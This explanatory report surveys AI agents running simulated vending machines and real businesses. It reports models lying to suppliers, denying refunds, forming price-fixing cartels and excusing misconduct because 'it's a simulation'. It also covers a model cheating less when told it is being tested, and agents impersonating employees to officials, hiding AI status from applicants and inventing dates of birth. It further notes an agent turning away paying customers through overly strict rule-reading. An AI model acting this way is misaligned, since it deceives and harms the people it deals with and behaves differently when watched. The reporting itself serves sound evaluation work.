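Opus 4.6, the first of these models, already treated deception as a business method. Claude World, a fan site, quotes the model's review of the year, in which it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also reports that the model avoided refunds. The review shows that not paying had become a policy by December. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 intended to break each promise at the time it was made, though Andon Labs describes the behaviour as lying about paying refunds.

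Opus 4.6's dealings with suppliers are easier to judge. According to Claude World, it told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got a 40% price cut. It had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier after that. It also claimed to have quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, figures that appeared nowhere in the simulation's data. If no such quote existed, the agent can't have forgotten the right one, but it might have produced the range as a plausible detail, as Claudius did with a payment account.

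GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026 that a model could compete without such methods. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in saying so, but Andon Labs also used GPT-5.5 as its example of a model that scored well without misconduct, and found that the prices the model cited matched reality.

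A model that quotes a wholesaler's prices accurately when running a simulated vending machine may still lie about its own work on other tasks. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of its attempts.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models became steadily more or less honest as they improved. Claude Opus 4.8 did not lie to suppliers as earlier Claude models had, but Fable 5 did so again two weeks later, and Opus 5 went further. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Two earlier OpenAI models had clean records, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

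### Cartels and broken agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, the agents also have to decide whether to fix prices. Price-fixing need not involve any false statements, but it costs customers money and is illegal between real competitors in many countries.

Agents make these agreements because both earn more than they would in a price war, and break them because the first to undercut the other can earn more still until the other retaliates. In an invented example, two agents buy bottled water at $1.00 a bottle. If both charge $3.00 and sell 10 bottles a day, each makes $20 a day. If one secretly cuts its price to $2.50 and sells 18 bottles, it makes $27, while its rival sells two and makes $4. If the rival retaliates until both charge $1.50 and sell 12 bottles each, each makes $6.

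According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, the price of water rose to $3, and it congratulated itself that its coordination had worked. It also deliberately steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. Several simulated months later, it denied doing so. The denial was false, but Andon Labs' rule might not settle whether it was a lie, because the original emails could have left the context window by then.

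Vending Times reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email under pseudonyms during a contest against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also lowers prices, so Opus 5's customers may have benefited from its dishonesty towards its rivals.

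Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran more tests in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the percentage of its emails that were about coordinating prices was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

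Opus 5.5 then reversed the pattern, rejecting collusion each of the roughly thirty times it considered it but continuing to lie to suppliers. Whatever made it refuse to fix prices did not make it honest in general.

Fable 5 had similarly uneven limits. It lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits might depend on how easily someone could detect an act, rather than how much harm it would do. Opus 5.5's behavior loosely fits this explanation, since an email proposing a cartel is plainly incriminating, while an invented quote looks like any other quote. A simpler possible explanation is that training could teach a model to recognize and refuse named crimes such as price-fixing and insurance fraud, whereas people often treat bluffing a supplier as part of the job.

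### Do the models know they are in a simulation?

The models' own reasoning shows that some of them identify their situation as a simulation, at least some of the time. When Opus 4.8 was deciding whether to join a price agreement, it considered whether joining could get it reported. It noted that "the sim" allowed agents to message competitors and had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, concluded that the rules did not forbid coordination, and joined. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34%, according to Andon Labs.

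Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse more directly, reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price-fixing deal, which it described as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Fable 5 evidently could still judge an act wrong when it knew about the simulation, which was one of several excuses it used.

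Awareness can also make a model more cautious. On another occasion, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both refusals protect customers equally well in the simulation, but fear of penalties would give an agent no reason to behave in a business where it thought nobody was watching.

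In an experiment outside the vending business, the blogger peralice (2026) tested whether telling a model that it is in a test changes how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes a task with a built-in opportunity to cheat, run with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger ran the test on one task in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

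Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the tasks in the benchmark peralice's group was developing. It did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming test that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. In some of its solutions, it also claimed to have used numbers slightly different from those in its code. If the code was still in its context window, those claims would be lies under Andon Labs' rule.

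Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 therefore responded to the idea of a test in nearly opposite ways, which may be due to what each believed about the test. A model that thinks "these customers aren't real" has a reason to misbehave, while one that thinks "somebody is measuring my behaviour" has a reason not to. Vending-Bench can prompt either thought, so the same model could behave differently depending on which one it has, and at least one of those behaviours would be an unreliable guide to what it would do in a shop with real customers.

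In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the Cambridge ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News that models have become aware of their situation, including their training and testing. Asked whether the chatbots people use could be lying to them, he said it was possible, but he thought it was less likely than in the simulation because companies put models through final rounds of testing and training before release. However, Opus 4.6 was a finished model that Anthropic had already announced, so its final training had not prevented what it did to its suppliers.

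One could also argue that a model that knows its suppliers are software has not lied to anyone. People who play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, deceive each other without being dishonest people, because all the players have accepted that bluffing is part of the game. The comparison works only if the model treats the whole business as a game. In the Opus 5.5 reasoning that Andon Labs quotes from the Eby-Brown case, the model just works out the prices and doesn't mention a simulation or a game.

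### Did the instructions invite it?

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 make the final bank balance the only measure of success, and the passages Andon Labs displays contain nothing about treating suppliers or customers fairly. Some tests have told the agent more bluntly to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance. The arena has also used instructions threatening that only the most profitable agents would survive the year, as quoted on a page titled *Andon Labs* that summarizes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

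A human employee who received such instructions might reasonably conclude that the company did not care how the money was made. But the threat of shutdown can't explain Opus 5.5's invented price history or its $1.00 soda quote, since it wrote both emails in runs without competitors. The instruction to maximize the balance creates a temptation to lie, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Andon Labs gives every model the same instructions, and GPT-6 Sol lied under them while GPT-6 Astra did not.

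More coherent agents can act on that temptation effectively. To use a false price history, an agent has to know the real prices, alter them consistently and remember what it told each supplier. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have done this, because it could not establish whether its own delivery had arrived. But short lies require little coherence. In 2025, the small model gpt-oss-20b invented four members of a pricing team after reasoning that it had no names to give. Better coherence has mainly let agents keep up a deception for longer and make more money from it.

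### Does lying pay?

GPT-6 Astra's record shows that an agent can make a high profit without being dishonest, and dishonest models have sometimes done badly. Fable 5 was the only model to start cartels in its arena games, and it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Honesty alone doesn't bring in money either. Andon Labs found no case of Opus 4.8 deceiving a supplier, but the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that an agent can learn to resist dishonest suppliers without becoming dishonest itself.

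An individual lie can still be profitable. A false quote got Opus 5.5 its sodas for $1.00, and a false claim of loyalty got Opus 4.6 a 40% discount. Opus 5.5 might have earned even less than its $9,235 if it had told the truth. GPT-6 Astra might have earned more by lying, or it might have lost time on suppliers who recognized the lies.

Comparing different models can't answer this, because they also differ in how well they bargain and what they stock. Researchers would have to run the same model with and without an instruction to be truthful to suppliers, and check that it obeyed. Six runs of each version would cost about $5,700 in model fees with Opus 5.5. Profits vary so much between runs that this test would probably detect only a large difference, but the emails would show much sooner whether the instruction had stopped the lies.

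## Do agents running real businesses still make things up?

Agents running real businesses do still make things up, though published accounts from 2026 describe forgotten tasks and bad decisions more often than fabrications. One agent told a journalist that it had ordered tea for a shop that didn't sell tea, another wrote to city officials under its employees' names, and a third entered false dates of birth on sign-up forms. No account describes an agent abandoning its business, as some did in the first simulations. But all of these businesses lost money, while the best models were making large profits from a simulated vending machine.

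### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, the shop run by Luna, opened on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to turn a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. Luna paid one worker $24 an hour and two others $22, though Observer reports only two full-time employees.

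Luna did much of the work of opening the shop. It found contractors and painters, chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. The employee handbook it wrote impressed the founders, and Backlund told Observer that Luna was good at setting prices and handling logistics.

Luna was worse at scheduling staff. SFist reports that it forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and got an employee to come in at the last minute. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report, may describe the same weekend, but it says Luna decided on a whim not to staff a busy period as planned, then changed its mind after talking to the team. Backlund acknowledged "scheduling mistakes", which could refer to either account. Later in April, scheduling errors closed the shop for three days.

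Luna also bought too many kinds of scented candle, and it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. The founders told the New York Times that Luna's memory impressed them less than its handbook. Forgetting could explain the sale of the seat covers, if Luna had a record of buying them but not of why. It is a less obvious explanation for the candles, which may have been a poor choice of stock.

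Some smaller errors came from the tools. Luna had trouble reproducing its own logo, and some printed merchandise showed only a circle instead of a smiley face. Over the shop's telephone, it misheard a request for an Olipop, a brand of soda, as one for a lollipop. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. RetailWire reports that Luna also tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan.

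### The tea order

NBC News called Luna several days before the shop opened. Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the shop. A few minutes after the call, it emailed, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes the exchange and NBC's statement that Luna lied about its own actions several times during the call.

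In its email, Luna blamed "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the circumstances. An agent has to answer within seconds on the phone, but it can look up its orders before sending an email. Luna also withdrew its claim within minutes, whereas Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop in 2025, had defended its claim about an invented colleague by making up more details.

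In a later interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed tea first among the things the shop stocked. The shop may have started selling tea by then, or Luna may have made the same mistake again.

Luna was also selective about telling job applicants that it was an AI. It deliberately left this out of a job listing, reasoning that disclosing it would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face, so the omission was not due to confusion about what it was.

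### The forgotten attendance policy

The best-documented lapse at Andon Market involved no invention at all. Luna's handbook said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna, by then running on Claude Opus 4.8, excused each of them. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes what happened next:

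1. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook.
2. Luna found the attendance policy and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no record of an earlier one.
3. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place.
4. Luna recommended dismissal, which Andon Labs' staff reviewed and carried out.

Luna's memory already contained the policy, so a larger store of notes would not have helped. Luna needed something to make it check the policy, such as a reminder that appeared whenever an employee clocked in late. The first vending agents also failed to check information they had stored.

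The problem continued with a newer model. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged this as "no issue". Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the first employee much sooner.

### The shop's finances

In the spring, Luna estimated that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, or about $7,800 a month. Set-up costs account for some of the fall, so the match may be partly luck, but Luna's estimate of its losses was evidently realistic. In 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro had believed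 it was down to its last few dollars when it still had half its money.

An SFGATE reporter who visited in September put the balance at about $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows the shop's iPad displaying the model name Claude Fable 5.2 and a button marked $26,247.21. It is unclear whether this figure is the bank balance, total sales or something else. If it is the balance, the shop had lost about $35,000 more since August.

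### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and hired two baristas.

The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. By 12 May, sales had reached only about $5,700 and less than $5,000 of the budget was left, although much of the spending was on one-time costs. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café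 had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model were at least as high as the café's revenue, before counting coffee or wages.

The baristas displayed Mona's odd purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of two of them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that used fresh ones.

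Other orders included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected Mona forgot its earlier orders once they had left the context window. This could explain why an agent would keep buying gloves, but not the mistake with the eggs, because Mona made it in the first week and could have avoided it just by finding out what equipment the kitchen had.

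Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista came in on his day off to receive it. At other times, Mona ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

Mona made its most serious false statements in emails to city officials, in which it posed as two employees. Observer reports that it impersonated one Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence because it believed officials would give a human priority. Mona had a reason for not writing as itself, so forgetting cannot explain the impersonation.

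### Fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

In its newest test, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Andon Labs let models choose what business to start. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, which launched on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, debit card, website, email and a way to take card payments. The agents could not contact potential customers uninvited. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

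All fifteen models lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* results on 5 December. The last row of the table estimates each model's spending by adding its revenue to its losses.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $697.91 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Average spending per business | $89 | $342 | $282 |

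GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 sold reports for building permits and programmes for funerals, but it spent more on advertising than it earned from sales. The figures exclude the cost of running the models.

Some sign-up forms gave the agents a reason to lie by asking for a date of birth, which a language model does not have. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Fable 5.2 refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

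The test lasted only 77 hours, which is too short to show much about long-term coherence. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose sales stopped soonest in the original vending simulation, kept selling for eight simulated days on average. An agent working around the clock can handle many messages in 77 hours, but it won't have to remember a policy it wrote months earlier.

### What kinds of errors were they?

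This table sorts the errors by their most likely cause. Some could go in another row. For instance, the missing staff on opening day count as poor judgement if Bloomberg's version is right. An empty cell means published accounts describe no such error.

| | Andon Market | Stockholm café | Online businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Tea order | Emails in employees' names | Dates of birth; products not yet available |
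| Forgotten task or fact | Opening-day staff; later schedule; seat covers; attendance policy | Wholesaler's deadlines; bread; repeated supplies | |
| Poor judgement | Candles; painter; silence about being an AI; lateness in July | Eggs; tinned tomatoes; ten orders in 48 hours | Customers turned away; too much advertising |
| Gap in tools | Logo; misheard soda; misread photographs | | |

Only four of the 23 entries are inventions, while seven are lapses of memory and nine are poor judgement. Inventions were more prominent in 2025. Claudius made up a colleague and a payment account, among other things, and Andon Labs' other vending agents invented staff, software and an inspection. Poor judgement was common in both years. Claudius gave away its profits in discounts, and Mona spent its budget on things the café did not need.

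These counts don't measure how often each kind of error happens, because journalists and Andon Labs chose which incidents to report. The work also changed, and an agent managing employees, shifts and a bread supplier has more details it can forget than one managing a small refrigerator. The lower share of fabricated claims is therefore only weak evidence that newer models make things up less.

The invented tea order, like the payment account invented in 2025, was a plausible detail that served no obvious purpose. The emails in employees' names and the false dates of birth, by contrast, helped the agents achieve a goal. Newer agents in the vending simulation also lied for a purpose when they gave suppliers false prices.

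### Why did the simulated profits not carry over?

The simulated vending machine has customers from the start, so an agent that stocks it and charges a reasonable price will make some sales, whereas a real shop has to persuade people to come in. The SFGATE reporter found Andon Market empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the stock looked like a collection of joke Christmas presents.

Andon Market also pays far more for its location, about $250 a day in rent compared with $2 a day for a simulated machine. At the sales Luna estimated in the spring, rent alone would have taken nearly all of the revenue, or even exceeded it. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, roughly twice what it was taking, so a human manager with a perfect memory could also have lost money there.

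Weak sales are therefore not evidence that an agent is incoherent. They may show that it chose the wrong products, but an agent can pursue a bad plan consistently. The forgotten attendance policy is much better evidence of incoherence, although it hardly affected the shop's sales. To find out how much of the loss was Luna's fault, Andon Labs would need to compare Luna's results with those of a human manager who had a similar shop, budget and rent.

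A model's behaviour in the simulation doesn't reliably predict what it will do in a real business either. Fable 5.2 was so cautious about money in Vending-Bench 2 that it missed bulk discounts, but it spent the most of the three models on its online businesses.

### How much did people help?

People at Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, helped with permits and opened Luna's bank and email accounts. They still approve significant purchases, NBC News reports. When Luna cancels shifts unexpectedly, they work out how to pay the employees. Petersson nevertheless describes the shop and the café as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026).

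The shop's workers correct Luna as well. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. He said it was almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. In Stockholm, the baristas stopped Mona from putting eggs in the high-speed oven.

This help makes a successful result hard to interpret. Suppose one agent makes 20 serious mistakes a month and its staff catch 19 of them, while another makes only one and nobody catches it. The two businesses could have identical accounts, but only the second agent could safely work alone. Luna dismissed a persistently late employee after Andon Labs had reminded it that its own rules existed, but someone who knew only about the dismissal might conclude that Luna had enforced them unprompted.

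Even in the new online test, it is unclear how much of the work people did. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a person.

In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna responded to a request for logs that separated its decisions from those of humans. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and gave a few examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. A complete log would be more useful, particularly if it recorded each time a person reminded the agent of something, rejected a purchase or ignored an instruction. Readers could then see whether newer models needed less help, even while the shop was still losing money.
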